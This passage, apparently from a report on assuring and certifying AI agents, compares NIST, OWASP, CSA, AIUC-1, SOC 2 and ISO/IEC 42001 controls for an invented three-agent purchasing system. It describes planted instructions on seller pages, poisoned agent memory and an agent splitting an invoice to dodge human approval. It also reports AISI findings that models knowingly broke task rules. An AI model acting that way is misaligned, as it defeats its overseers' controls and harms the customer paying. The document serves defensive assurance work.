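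The last step is to record which edition of each source the framework uses. OWASP may reorder or replace its ten risks in a later edition, so a reference to "ASI07" without a year could later point to a different risk.

### Dividing controls between suppliers and customers

The AI Controls Matrix is particularly useful for deciding who does what, because it indicates which party normally owns each control or shares it with others. It distinguishes five roles:

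- The cloud service provider supplies the computing infrastructure.
- The model provider develops the model and makes it available.
- The orchestrated service provider runs the layer that connects models to tools and data.
- The application provider offers the finished product.
- The AI customer uses it.

One company can have several of these roles. The supplier of the purchasing system is the application provider, and if it built the software that coordinates the three agents, it is the orchestrated service provider too. The pump company is the customer, so it would be responsible for deciding which sellers go on the approved list.

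These roles describe the supply chain behind one service, so the online marketplace and sellers that run their own agents do not clearly fit any of them. A framework for the purchasing system has to add roles for both. Otherwise, controls that only the marketplace can apply, such as monitoring prices across all sellers, will be assigned to a party that cannot carry them out.

### What an overlay does to SP 800-53

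NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, an announcement from August 2025, defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and extra guidance. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, whoever writes one can select controls from the catalogue, modify them for unusual risks, supplement them with guidance and fill in their blanks. Here is how the supplier might do each of these for the purchasing system:

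| Operation | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Select | Add IA-9, which requires services and applications to prove their identity before they communicate. None of the three baselines includes it. |
| Fill in a blank | In IA-9, name the coordinating agent, the research agent and the payment agent separately. |
| Modify | Tighten AC-6, on least privilege, so that the research agent can never edit seller records. |
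| Supplement | Add guidance to SI-10, on checking inputs, that a correctly formatted report can still contain a false claim. |

The first row shows why agents need an overlay. Without changes, even the high baseline has no control that specifically requires a supplier's agents to authenticate themselves to each other.

NIST has published neither its single-agent overlay nor its multi-agent overlay. Its project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both as "proposed use cases". The page's two documents are the August 2025 concept paper, which outlines all five planned overlays, and a January 2026 annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that scores loan applications or forecasts demand. NIST called the outline a discussion draft and collected comments on it until 13 February to prepare for a first public draft. The change of name from COSAiS to COSIS did not alter earlier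 documents. A supplier that advertises compliance with "NIST's agent overlay" is therefore citing something that does not exist, although it can write an overlay by the same method and label it as its own.

The plans also show what the finished overlays may leave out. The plans focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, but sellers' agents can settle on high prices without stealing, altering or blocking any information. NIST also describes a multi-agent system as several agents that work "in concert" and operate cooperatively. That fits the three agents inside the purchasing system, but not a negotiation between the coordinating agent and a seller's agent, whose interests conflict.

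According to Digital Health Insights, the concept paper states that organisations can use the overlays singly or in combination, but that they will not be a comprehensive set of controls for a whole enterprise. The pump company would still need ordinary controls for its staff, offices and network.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's work on identity is further along, but it has not yet produced controls for agents either. In February, NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public how a company should identify its agents and what information an agent's identity must include. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

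NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future* draws on those comments and argues that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents, beginning with shared passwords. If the head of purchasing lets all three agents log in under her name, the records will show that she paid the invoice, and nobody can tell which agent paid it or whether she knew. Each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The same problem arises when someone runs an agent on their own computer under their own account. NIST recommends confining such agents, for example in a sandbox.

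The next mistake concerns API keys and bearer tokens, which are strings that software presents to access a service. Neither proves who is presenting it, so anyone who finds a copy in a log or configuration file can use it. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly, allow only specific actions and work only with the intended service. A token can also be tied to a secret cryptographic key that the sender must prove it has, so that a stolen copy of the token is useless on its own. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens.

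Permissions should also shrink as one agent delegates work to another. The coordinating agent may be able to order from any approved seller, but when it calls the payment agent, it should pass on authority to pay one invoice only. Standards for passing such limits along a chain of agents are still in development, so a supplier can implement them among its own three agents now but cannot assume that other companies' software will support them.

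NIST is sceptical of the common remedy of asking a person to approve everything. People who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading, and attackers already exploit this habit by flooding employees with login prompts until they accept one. A control that requires human approval should therefore limit how many requests each approver receives, and a tester could add some bad requests to check whether the approver notices them. The person could instead approve a plan in advance, so that the agent asks again only when it needs to depart from the plan.

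Agents can also ask people for information during a task. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, allows such requests but warns against using them for sensitive data. If an agent could ask for its user's password, it could impersonate the user, which would defeat the purpose of giving the agent its own identity.

On 27 October 2026 NIST published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). In the August post, NIST had said it would cover the principles that a durable design needs. Design tenets are more general than controls, so a scheme owner who wants to use them has to write a requirement, a test and a pass criterion for each. NIST also plans an online resource hub and formal publications.

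Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* points out that the project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may include them. Consumers' agents are also harder to identify, because a shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if the customer has shared a password. NIST's work can therefore help the pump company much more with managing its own agents than with handling an unknown seller's agent.

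### A crosswalk for messages between agents

A control on message authentication shows how a crosswalk works. In the supplier's version, each agent must prove its identity before another agent accepts a message from it, and the receiving agent's software must reject any message altered since it was written. The table compares this version with SP 800-53, the AI Controls Matrix and OWASP's Top 10.

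| | SP 800-53 | AI Controls Matrix | OWASP Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's identity | **Exact:** IA-9, if its blank names each agent | **Partial:** IAM-14 requires certificates or an equivalent for system identities, but several agents may share one | **Exact in subject:** ASI07 suggests separate credentials for each agent |
| Unaltered content | **Partial:** SC-8 can protect the integrity of information in transit | **Partial:** CEK-03 requires cryptographic protection of stored and transmitted data | **Exact in subject:** ASI07 suggests signed messages |
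| Similar in wording only | IA-2 authenticates employees and links their identity to "processes acting on behalf of" them | IAM-14 also requires multifactor login, which is for people | ASI09 concerns trust between agents and people |

IA-2 is the easiest of these to misread as a control for agents, because it covers processes that act on somebody's behalf, and an agent is such a process. The control establishes who the employee is and attaches that identity to the software. Three agents working for the same employee could all carry her identity, and the payment agent would still be unable to tell which of the other two had sent a message.

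The match with IA-9 depends on how the supplier fills in the blank. If it writes "the purchasing system", all three agents can share one credential, and the match is only partial. A crosswalk that lists control numbers without the chosen values would not show this.

SC-8 protects a message only while it is travelling. If the research agent saves its report in a shared file and the coordinating agent opens it an hour later, someone could edit the file in between without violating SC-8. An optional enhancement in SP 800-53, AU-10(1), would largely fix this by binding the identity of whoever produced a piece of information to the information itself. The encryption required by CEK-03 keeps outsiders from reading a message but, depending on the method, may not show who wrote it or whether it has changed.

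OWASP's ASI07 is the closest match to what the supplier wants because it was written specifically for communication between agents. However, its mitigations are suggestions, so an assessor cannot fail a supplier for choosing a different one. The crosswalk should therefore have one column for how well the subjects match and another for whether the source imposes a requirement.

Once the supplier has recorded the matches, it can reuse its evidence. Suppose a tester sends the payment agent 100 messages from an unregistered agent and 100 altered messages from a registered one, and the software rejects them all. That result, together with a list showing that each agent has its own credential, supports IA-9 and part of SC-8. It also supports the half of IAM-14 that concerns systems, but the supplier has to show separately that its staff use multifactor login.

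Even perfect message authentication would not have stopped the dishonest seller in the purchasing example, because the research agent did write the summary and nobody altered it on the way. Evidence of message authentication should therefore not count towards the separate control on where approvals and bank details may come from.

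## The certification programmes on offer and what each one examines

Once the supplier of the purchasing system has its controls in place, its customers may want an outsider to vouch for those controls. The supplier can choose AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 or STAR for AI, which builds on the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. A combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering is in pilot.

### The six domains of AIUC-1

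AIUC-1 belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private American firm that also insures agents. The auditing firm Schellman, which assesses agents against the standard, says that people from Anthropic founded AIUC and that the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE helped develop AIUC-1. However, arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software-quality website, cautions that one small company drives the initiative.

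In July 2026 AIUC answered a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* explains who does what in a certification and cites many of the standard's controls by number. AIUC included the standard's 15 July 2026 release with its submission. Fin, a company that sells certified customer-service agents, says on its page *AIUC-1 Certification* that AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Two certificates from the same year can therefore be based on different versions.

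In a control number such as D003.2, the letter stands for the domain, the three digits for a requirement, and the last digit for one control that helps meet it. The table gives examples from five domains.

| Domain | Some of the controls AIUC names | What this could mean in the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| A: Data and privacy | Policies on input and output data, limits on data access, separation of customers | Another customer's agents cannot read the pump company's negotiated prices |
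| B: Security | Adversarial testing (the tester plays the attacker), access control, penetration testing | A tester plants instructions on a product page |
| C: Safety | A list of risks with regular reviews, testing and approval before release, tests for harmful or out-of-scope output | The coordinating agent declines to draft a dismissal letter |
| D: Reliability | Safeguards against invented facts, a list of permitted tools, transaction limits | The payment agent can use the payment tool and nothing else |
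| E: Accountability | Plans for failures, approval of changes, activity logs | The log shows which agent forwarded an invoice |

The sixth domain, society, concerns harm that reaches beyond the supplier and its customers.

### What a supplier can leave out

Suppliers do not have to meet everything in AIUC-1, because some requirements are optional and some controls within a requirement are only supplemental. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, which reproduces requirement D004 as of about April 2026, marks the requirement as mandatory and its single control as core. AIUC's July filing lists C007 (detecting and reviewing high-risk output), C009 (ways for people to intervene) and E013 (quality management) as optional.

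Human oversight is where this makes the most difference. AIUC names five kinds of evidence for it:

- detection and review of high-risk output
- mechanisms for intervention
- workflows for human review
- human approval before an agent uses a sensitive tool
- records of what the agent did

The first four are optional or supplemental. A payment agent that never waits for human approval could apparently earn the certificate if it met the other requirements. The pump company may regard the $5,000 approval rule as its main protection, but an auditor might never have examined it.

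Requirement E017 is optional too. It covers documents about the system, including evidence of how the supplier and the customer share responsibility. Without it, the pump company could receive a valid certificate and still not know which controls it has to run itself. The company should therefore ask for the list of optional requirements and supplemental controls that the supplier selected.

### From scoping to certificate

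Sensiba, an accounting firm that AIUC has approved as an assessor, begins an assessment by defining the product or agent, identifying the people responsible, reviewing the system's architecture and agreeing on the evidence it will need. The supplier chooses the scope. Schellman reports that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, those that decide most on their own, have access to the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. In the purchasing system that would probably be the payment agent, although the dishonest seller's text enters through the research agent.

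The requirements that apply to a system depend on what it can do, how it is built and where it runs. For example, auditors do not check transaction limits on a chatbot that cannot spend money.

AIUC's staff then check the supplier's policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures against the standard and help the supplier close any gaps. AIUC therefore advises on a system that it later tests and certifies. In the version of Schellman's description republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, technical testing comes next and the full audit last. Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks, and Fin says four to ten.

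An outside auditor approved by AIUC assesses the controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, then reviews all the material and issues the certificate.

In the audit, the assessor needs evidence that the supplier designed a control properly and that the control worked in the deployed system. For a transaction limit, the configuration file would show the design, and a log of refused payments would show that the limit worked. AIUC advises against relying on the model's stated reasoning, since it may differ from the steps the model took. AIUC prefers records of what the agent read, which tools it called with which values, whose permissions it used, and where a person or a rule intervened. Lee and Park's pricing experiments support that preference.

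BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards company's page for the service, describes a combination of adversarial testing and structured audit. This is sensible because each catches faults that the other misses. Suppose the purchasing system correctly sends every payment above $5,000 to a person for approval. An auditor who reads the configuration will be satisfied, but a tester who submits a $9,000 invoice may find that the agents split it into two payments of $4,500, which go through without anyone's approval.

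### AIUC's example of a payment tool

AIUC's filing includes a short hypothetical case that is close to the purchasing system. An agent might attempt an unauthorised refund or call the wrong payment tool. The objective is that it can use only approved tools, within the authority and limits assigned to it. The evidence then comes in three layers:

1. The supplier shows how it implemented the control. It produces the settings that authorise and validate tools (D003.1), the rate or transaction limits (D003.2) and the records of tool calls (D003.3). If it selected the supplemental control, it also shows that a person approves sensitive actions (D003.4).
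2. An independent tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and decide things outside its scope (D004.1).
3. The final report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and retests, the remaining risk and any conditions on approval.

The customer then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. AIUC states that neither the assessor nor the supplier can make that decision.

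The dishonest seller's $4,800 invoice is hard for these controls to catch, because the payment agent stayed within its permissions and the amount was too small to require human approval. A tool-call test might also have missed it.

Two other controls are more likely to expose the weakness. Adversarial testing (B001.1) could do so if the testers attack the research agent through a web page and then watch what the payment agent does. Source attribution (D001.2) could do so if the supplier applies it to messages between its own agents as well as to answers for people. The attribution would then show the coordinating agent that the seller's approval came from the seller's own page.

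AIUC lists vendor due diligence (E006.1) under the choice of AI products and suppliers, so it would not prompt a check on other vendors, such as a seller of pump parts.

### Quarterly tests and yearly renewal

A certificate is valid for 12 months, according to Fin, and AIUC's filing refers to an annual reassessment. Requirement D004, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, calls for outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months, with a report of those tests as evidence. AIUC's filing also lists outside tests for harmful output, output beyond the agent's scope, invented facts and customer-defined risks.

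Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. If the supplier passed its audit in January and the pump company is choosing a system in November, the certificate is ten months old, but there should be test results from the autumn.

None of the outside tests AIUC lists is specifically about interactions between agents, though the scope can include several agents and AIUC recommends that assessments of financial systems cover their interactions. The test for customer-defined risks (C012.1) looks like the easiest place to cover them. A large customer could ask its supplier for a test in which a seller's agent makes false claims during a negotiation, and the supplier could pass the request to AIUC.

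### What certified companies have published

KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to obtain an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers only aIQ Capture, an agent platform KPMG developed. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented facts, conversations in high-risk fields, unsafe content and prompt injection.

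That disclosure is useful because it gives a number and names the kinds of attack. But the total covers at least four kinds of test, so it does not show how many injections the testers tried, how many succeeded at first, or what success rate the testers would accept. It also matters where they placed the instructions, because an instruction typed by a user tests something different from one in a document that the platform retrieves.

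In May, Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced a certificate for its Field Agents after an assessment by Schellman. Fieldguide also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. Its announcement presents the result as validation that the agents "operate safely" in demanding audit work, which is more than the certificate can show. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

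In a third announcement, in November, BlackLine described itself as the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Each of the three companies was the first in a category, which is a sign of how new the programme is but doesn't show how well the products performed.

AIUC has listed what a better disclosure would contain, although it wrote the list for banks' internal records. The record should identify the configuration assessed and its approved limits, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, open findings and conditions, and the events that require a new assessment. If the purchasing system's supplier gave its customers those items and the test results, they could judge how far the certificate applies to them.

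### What the AICPA and AIUC announced

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced a partnership with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Their combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance is in a pilot phase, with the full launch expected in early 2027, according to *Audit & assurance*, a news page in the AICPA's own magazine, Journal of Accountancy. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) prematurely describes it as already launched.

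A type 2 SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certification together tell a buyer more than either does alone, because they produce different evidence. The SOC 2 report covers a past period, so it can show that the payment agent's spending limit was in force throughout the year. AIUC-1 testing includes attacks on the agents, which a SOC 2 report normally does not, but each round shows only how the system behaved on the days of testing.

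Only licensed independent accountants may perform SOC 2 examinations, and only firms approved by AIUC may perform AIUC-1 audits. A firm that meets both conditions could in principle deliver both. Schellman and Sensiba are both accounting firms and approved AIUC-1 auditors. Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that the firm was a fully accredited assessor, where "accredited" refers to AIUC's own approval.

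The name "assurance certification" can also be confusing, because only the AIUC-1 half results in a certificate. A customer told that a supplier has the joint assurance should also ask for the SOC 2 report, which has the most detailed list of tests.

The SOC 2 criteria may change soon. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is consulting on new criteria until 15 January 2027. Joint reports from the first months of 2027 may therefore still use the old criteria, and a buyer comparing two suppliers should check that both reports use the same ones.

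### SOC 2 without AIUC-1

Many suppliers will already have a SOC 2 report and offer it as proof that their agents are secure. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the criteria behind the report as a framework for assessing controls over an organisation's information systems. The criteria cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is always included, and the supplier chooses whether to add the others.

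Processing integrity is the optional category most relevant to the purchasing system. It covers whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised, which is close to what the pump company wants from a payment agent. A supplier could leave this category out and still have a clean report.

If the supplier did include it and described the payment software's check against the approved list, the auditor might sample the past year's payments and confirm that the software had checked each account. That would be strong evidence about the check, but it would not reveal that the research agent treats what it reads on sellers' pages as true, unless management had described a control against this.

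A SOC 2 report normally also lists the controls that the supplier expects its customers to operate. For the pump company, these would probably include having its own finance staff keep the approved list accurate. A SOC 2 report can be more helpful on this point than an AIUC-1 certificate, for which evidence of shared responsibility is optional.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 certification requires evidence of a documented management system with controls for risk and for the AI's life cycle, according to Fini, another seller of customer-service agents. An accredited certifier audits the management system and then continues to monitor it. Both organisations that develop AI and those that only use it can be certified, so the pump company and its supplier could each obtain the certificate.

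An auditor visiting the supplier would ask who is responsible for the purchasing system, how the company assesses risks and effects on people, what happens after an incident, and whether senior managers review the results. The company must also state which of the standard's reference controls it applies and justify any it leaves out. That statement is worth asking for because the certificate is usually a single page with a line or two on scope.

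For prompt injection, the auditor might confirm that the supplier lists it in its risk register, makes the head of security responsible for it, and tests for it each quarter, without planting any text on a web page to see how good those tests are. But a supplier with these routines is more likely to notice when a new model behaves worse than the old one, and a yearly test of one version reveals little about that.

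Zeltser therefore advises buyers to check whether a supplier with an AIUC-1 certificate also has ISO/IEC 42001. KPMG obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before its AIUC-1 certificate. Two audits may be expensive for a small supplier. If the supplier can afford only one and the pump company's main worry is a wrong payment, AIUC-1 is more directly relevant.

### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI assesses suppliers against the AI Controls Matrix. It launched with two levels. The lower one relies on the supplier's own answers to a questionnaire, and the higher one involves an outside assessment. At the lower level, the supplier of the purchasing system could answer that its agents authenticate themselves to each other without any outsider having tested this by trying to send a forged message.

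The programme's most practical feature is its public STAR Registry, where customers can look up suppliers without contacting them. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to the registry so that buyers can identify suppliers whose agents have passed. However, "listed in STAR" is now less informative, because it can mean a completed questionnaire, an outside assessment of a company or a tested agent, and buyers have to open the entry to see which.

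The matrix assigns each control to a role, so a STAR entry can also help settle which controls the supplier and the pump company are each responsible for. It cannot do this for the marketplace or the sellers' agents.

### The programmes side by side

The joint AICPA and AIUC offering combines the first and last rows of this table.

| Programme | What it covers | Is behaviour tested? | Interacting agents | Validity | Issuer | What others can see |
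|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Identified agent systems | Yes, with tests of tool calls at least every three months | Can be in scope, but AIUC lists no outside test specific to them | One year | AIUC, after an audit by an approved firm | STAR Registry entry and whatever the supplier releases |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | No, though the auditor may check that the organisation tests | Only as far as the organisation's own risk assessment covers them | Normally three years, with surveillance | A certification body | The certificate and its scope |
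| STAR for AI | An organisation's AI controls, against the AI Controls Matrix | Not as a standard part | Mainly through general controls on identity and access | Depends on the level | The Cloud Security Alliance lists the result | Public registry entry |
| SOC 2, type 2 | Controls over a described information system | The auditor tests controls, and agents only where a described control involves them | Only if the system description includes them | No expiry date; covers a stated past period | An independent accounting firm | A report for customers and others who know the system |

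Every programme is weakest in the fourth column. A system of three agents can pass any of them without a test of how one agent's mistake affects the next, unless the supplier or a customer asks for one.

### What the pump company should ask for

If the supplier offers an AIUC-1 certificate, the pump company should request the latest quarterly test results and check whether they include attacks on the research agent. A certificate for the payment agent alone would provide little evidence about the hidden text. The company should also ask whether D003.4 was among the selected controls, because the $5,000 approval rule was examined only if it was.

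The pump company can learn from a SOC 2 report whether the payment software enforced the limit and the approved list over a whole year. It should read the system description first, because if that covers the supplier's website and billing software but not the agents, the rest of the report does not apply to the agents. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is most relevant to a long contract, during which the company will depend on how the supplier handles models and attacks that do not exist yet.

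All of these documents concern the supplier. They do not cover the marketplace's price monitoring, the honesty of a seller's agent or how carefully the pump company's finance staff approve new sellers. AIUC recommends that banks check how a certified product is set up in their own environment, and the same advice applies to the pump company. It could create a dummy seller with a hidden line on its page, connect the purchasing system to a test account and see whether the invoice gets paid. This would take an afternoon and would test the company's own limits, list and permissions, which the supplier's certifier has probably never seen.

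## Defining what is certified and when a change ends the certificate

A certificate covers only the system that its scope describes. The pump company's copy of the purchasing system may differ from that description when it arrives, or the supplier may change it later. A good scope statement lets the company notice both the initial differences and the later changes.

### Writing the scope

A bad scope statement would be "The supplier's AI purchasing agent meets the requirements for security and safety." A reader cannot tell whether the certifier examined one agent or all three, which model the agents used, or whether they could spend money during the tests. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that wording like "the agent" usually means the certificate doesn't cover what the customer uses. The certifier ignores whatever the scope leaves out. Responsibility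 for those parts then lies elsewhere, as the University of York's *Defining system scope* explains for robots and other autonomous systems.

AIUC's filing to the Financial Stability Board has two useful terms for what a scope should describe. The system boundary lists the system's parts, such as models, instructions, tools and memory. The operating envelope is the tasks, data, counterparties, actions and limits within which the system is approved to work. The better statement below covers both, with invented details.

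| Element | Scope of the certificate |
|---|---|
| Agents | The coordinating, research and payment agents, tested while connected |
| Model | Model M, version 7.2, for all three agents, with automatic updates switched off |
| Instructions | Release 31, identified by its digital fingerprint |
| Tools | A web reader (research agent), marketplace messages (coordinating agent) and the payment service (payment agent) |
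| Memory | The coordinating agent keeps notes on sellers for 90 days. The other two keep nothing between tasks. |
| Permissions | The payment agent pays only accounts on the approved list. No agent can edit the list. |
| Data | The customer's orders, invoices and approved list, and public web pages |
| Human approvals | A person approves every payment above $5,000. Customers can set a lower figure. |
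| Counterparties | Sellers' agents registered on the marketplace |
| Outside the scope | The marketplace's software, the sellers' agents, and the customer's choice of approved sellers |

The model needs a version number because providers often offer a general name that points to their latest version. A supplier that uses the general name can get a new model without changing anything itself.

The certificate also needs to identify the agent's exact instructions, because small changes in wording can affect how a language model behaves, a weakness that Reid and colleagues list. Publishing the instructions would help attackers, and requirement B003 of AIUC-1 calls for limiting the release of such technical details. The certificate can instead include a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. The code changes if anyone edits a single word, but nobody can work out the text from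 it.

The approval threshold is a maximum because customers choose their own. The pump company's $5,000 is just within the range the certifier tested. A customer that wants $8,000 can see that the certifier did not test a threshold that high.

### The missing definition of "AI agent"

Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor also chooses which tools, data flows and operating setting to include. The supplier of the purchasing system could call the research agent a "search feature" and certify only the payment agent. The certificate would be accurate, but nobody would have tested the route that the dishonest seller used.

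Later versions have not settled this. The requirements and controls in the release of 15 July 2026 still use the term without defining it, and AIUC explains separately how to work out which requirements apply to a system. A week later, AIUC proposed two clear definitions, but for the Financial Stability Board's glossary rather than its own requirements. It defined an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can, with some autonomy, choose, order and carry out actions. It defined an "agentic system" as the whole arrangement in which agents operate, including other agents and the people who oversee them.

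Adopting a definition would only partly answer the objection. The ISO definition, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* reproduces for Australian companies, covers any automated system that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve a goal. This is broad enough to include a thermostat as well as the research agent. The supplier could also call the research agent an agent and still leave it out of the scope. The University of York notes that someone has to decide whether to treat interacting systems separately or as a whole, but the practical guidance on its page still reads "To be determined".

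A scheme owner could close most of the gap with a rule on minimum scope. The scope would have to include every agent that the supplier controls and whose output can change an action the certificate covers. Certifying the payment agent would then bring in the coordinating agent, which sends it invoices, and the research agent, which supplies the claims behind them. Sellers' agents would stay out of scope because the supplier cannot change them, so testers would act as the sellers' agents.

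### Sorting changes by what they put in doubt

AIUC suggests that banks define a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the operating envelope or an earlier conclusion about the system. It prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one where the bank can show which parts the change leaves alone. A certifier can build three categories on that idea:

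- **No action:** The change stays inside the scope and cannot affect a test result. The supplier records it.
- **Partial retest:** The supplier can show which results the change might affect. The certifier repeats those tests before release and amends the scope if necessary.
- **New certification:** Nobody can tell which results still hold, or the system can now do something of a kind that nobody tested.

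| What changes | No action | Partial retest | New certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None | A newer version from the same provider | Another provider's model together with rewritten instructions |
| Tools | A clearer help page for staff | A currency converter that only reads data | A tool that lets the research agent send email |
| Spending limit | $5,000 to $4,000 | $5,000 to $50,000 | No human approval at any amount |
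| Memory | New notes within the 90 days | Notes kept for a year | Notes shared between customers |

A model upgrade casts doubt on every result that depends on how the agents behave, so this partial retest is large. The evidence that the system refuses to pay unlisted accounts remains valid, because ordinary software enforces that rule. Suppliers that place their controls outside the model therefore have less to retest after each upgrade.

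Even a tool that only reads data gives attackers a new place to hide instructions. A tool can also change after the supplier connects it if someone else runs it. AIUC-1's requirement B006 includes an optional measure to monitor tool definitions for unauthorised changes after approval.

Raising the spending limit makes each mistake more expensive, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose the certifier accepted that one planted invoice in a hundred might get through. With a $5,000 limit, the expected loss is at most $50 per attempt. With a $50,000 limit, it is at most $500. To keep it at $50, the certifier could accept no more than one in a thousand, and there may have been too few original tests to show a rate that low.

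Memory is the hardest to handle because it grows without anyone deciding to change anything. In March, a seller might persuade the coordinating agent to note that the seller's invoices never need checking, and that note could affect a payment in May. Testing with an empty memory only shows how the system behaves when it is first used. The certifier should also test it with 90 days of notes, including some planted ones. Only then can memory growth within that period count as no change.

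### Who sorts the changes

Under AIUC-1's requirement E004, the supplier decides which changes need formal internal approval and names a person to approve each. The standard's examples are the choice of model, material changes to the main instructions, added or removed safeguards, changes to the user's workflow, and any change that raises or lowers performance on the supplier's tests by 10%. E004 does not require the supplier to tell its customers or to seek a new certificate.

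The 10% figure is also a poor guide for security. If the agents resisted 99 of 100 planted instructions before an update and 90 afterwards, the score has fallen by about 9%, just under the threshold, but successful attacks have risen from one to ten. A threshold on the failure rate works better for rare failures. Each release should also be compared with the certified version, because a supplier that compares it with the previous release could let the score fall by a few points every month without ever reaching the threshold.

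The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*, the audit guide to the AI Controls Matrix, is stricter on one point. Its control A&A-03 calls for independent assessments both at planned times and after "significant changes". Somebody still has to decide which changes are significant, and a supplier that pays for each assessment has an incentive to classify very few changes that way.

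The certifier can take over that decision. AACI, which certifies healthcare organisations for three years at a time, requires them to report changes that may affect their certificate. It then reviews the nature and impact of each change and may widen or narrow the scope, according to AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate*. The certifier also needs a full list of changes so that it can catch any that a supplier has wrongly judged harmless. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asks for such a list when a company applies for "accreditation" of a detection tool, meaning approval of the technology itself. On the form in *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy*, Ofcom asks for the previously accredited version, the versions that followed it, and a change log.

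### Why the choice of model matters

A model upgrade never belongs under "No action", because the new model may break rules more often than the old one. If, for example, the old model cheated in 1% of its tasks and the new one cheats in 60%, a control that worked before the upgrade could fail most of the time after it.

If both models came from the same provider, a scope that named only the provider would cover either. A supplier might well switch from one to the other to save money, and its customers would see the same product with the same certificate.

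Any control that relies on an agent to follow a rule can fail if the agent cheats. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or takes an explicitly prohibited action. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, but in its cybersecurity tests some models recognised a rule and broke it anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable. A purchasing agent that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol might split a $9,000 invoice to avoid approval even after noting that it must not.

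A cheating rate measures only one part of security. A model that almost never breaks its rules may still be misled by a false claim on a seller's page, and a low rate is not evidence that passwords and data are safe. Results from cybersecurity tests also cannot predict how often the purchasing system would cheat with its particular tools and instructions, so the certifier has to test a new model inside the system itself.

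### Scheduled retests and tests after a change

New models can arrive much faster than certificates expire. If a provider released one every month, about three would appear between quarterly tests and twelve between yearly audits. No supplier would adopt them all, but any of them could become the basis of a certified product.

Scheduled retests, such as AIUC-1's quarterly ones, have a predictable cost. They can also expose new weaknesses in an unchanged system, because attackers keep finding new methods. Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* argues that a pass from a year ago reveals very little about today's system, though Fieldguide sells a certified product and has an interest in praising the schedule. The drawback is that changes made between tests go untested until the next one. If a supplier changes its model at a random time, customers will wait an average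 of six and a half weeks for the next quarterly test, or half a year for the next annual audit. If the supplier changes it the day after a quarterly test, they will wait almost three months.

A test triggered by the change closes that gap if the certifier completes it before release. The supplier must then pay for tests at unpredictable times and may have to delay a product while it waits for a tester. This can discourage useful changes, such as switching to a newer model that resists planted instructions better. The rules should therefore let a supplier install an urgent security repair at once and test it within a few days. Triggered tests also depend on someone noticing the change, which is difficult when another company alters a tool or the agent's memory slowly fills up.

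### Continuous evidence from logs

Logs can reveal some changes that suppliers fail to report. If the purchasing system records the model version with every request, the certifier can compare the record with the scope each day to detect a switch. The same logs can show whether the payment software refused every unlisted account and whether a person approved every large payment.

Keeping and examining the records requires storage and either staff or software, and it risks giving a certifier access to customers' prices and bank details. The supplier usually keeps the logs, so the certifier also needs some protection against edited ones.

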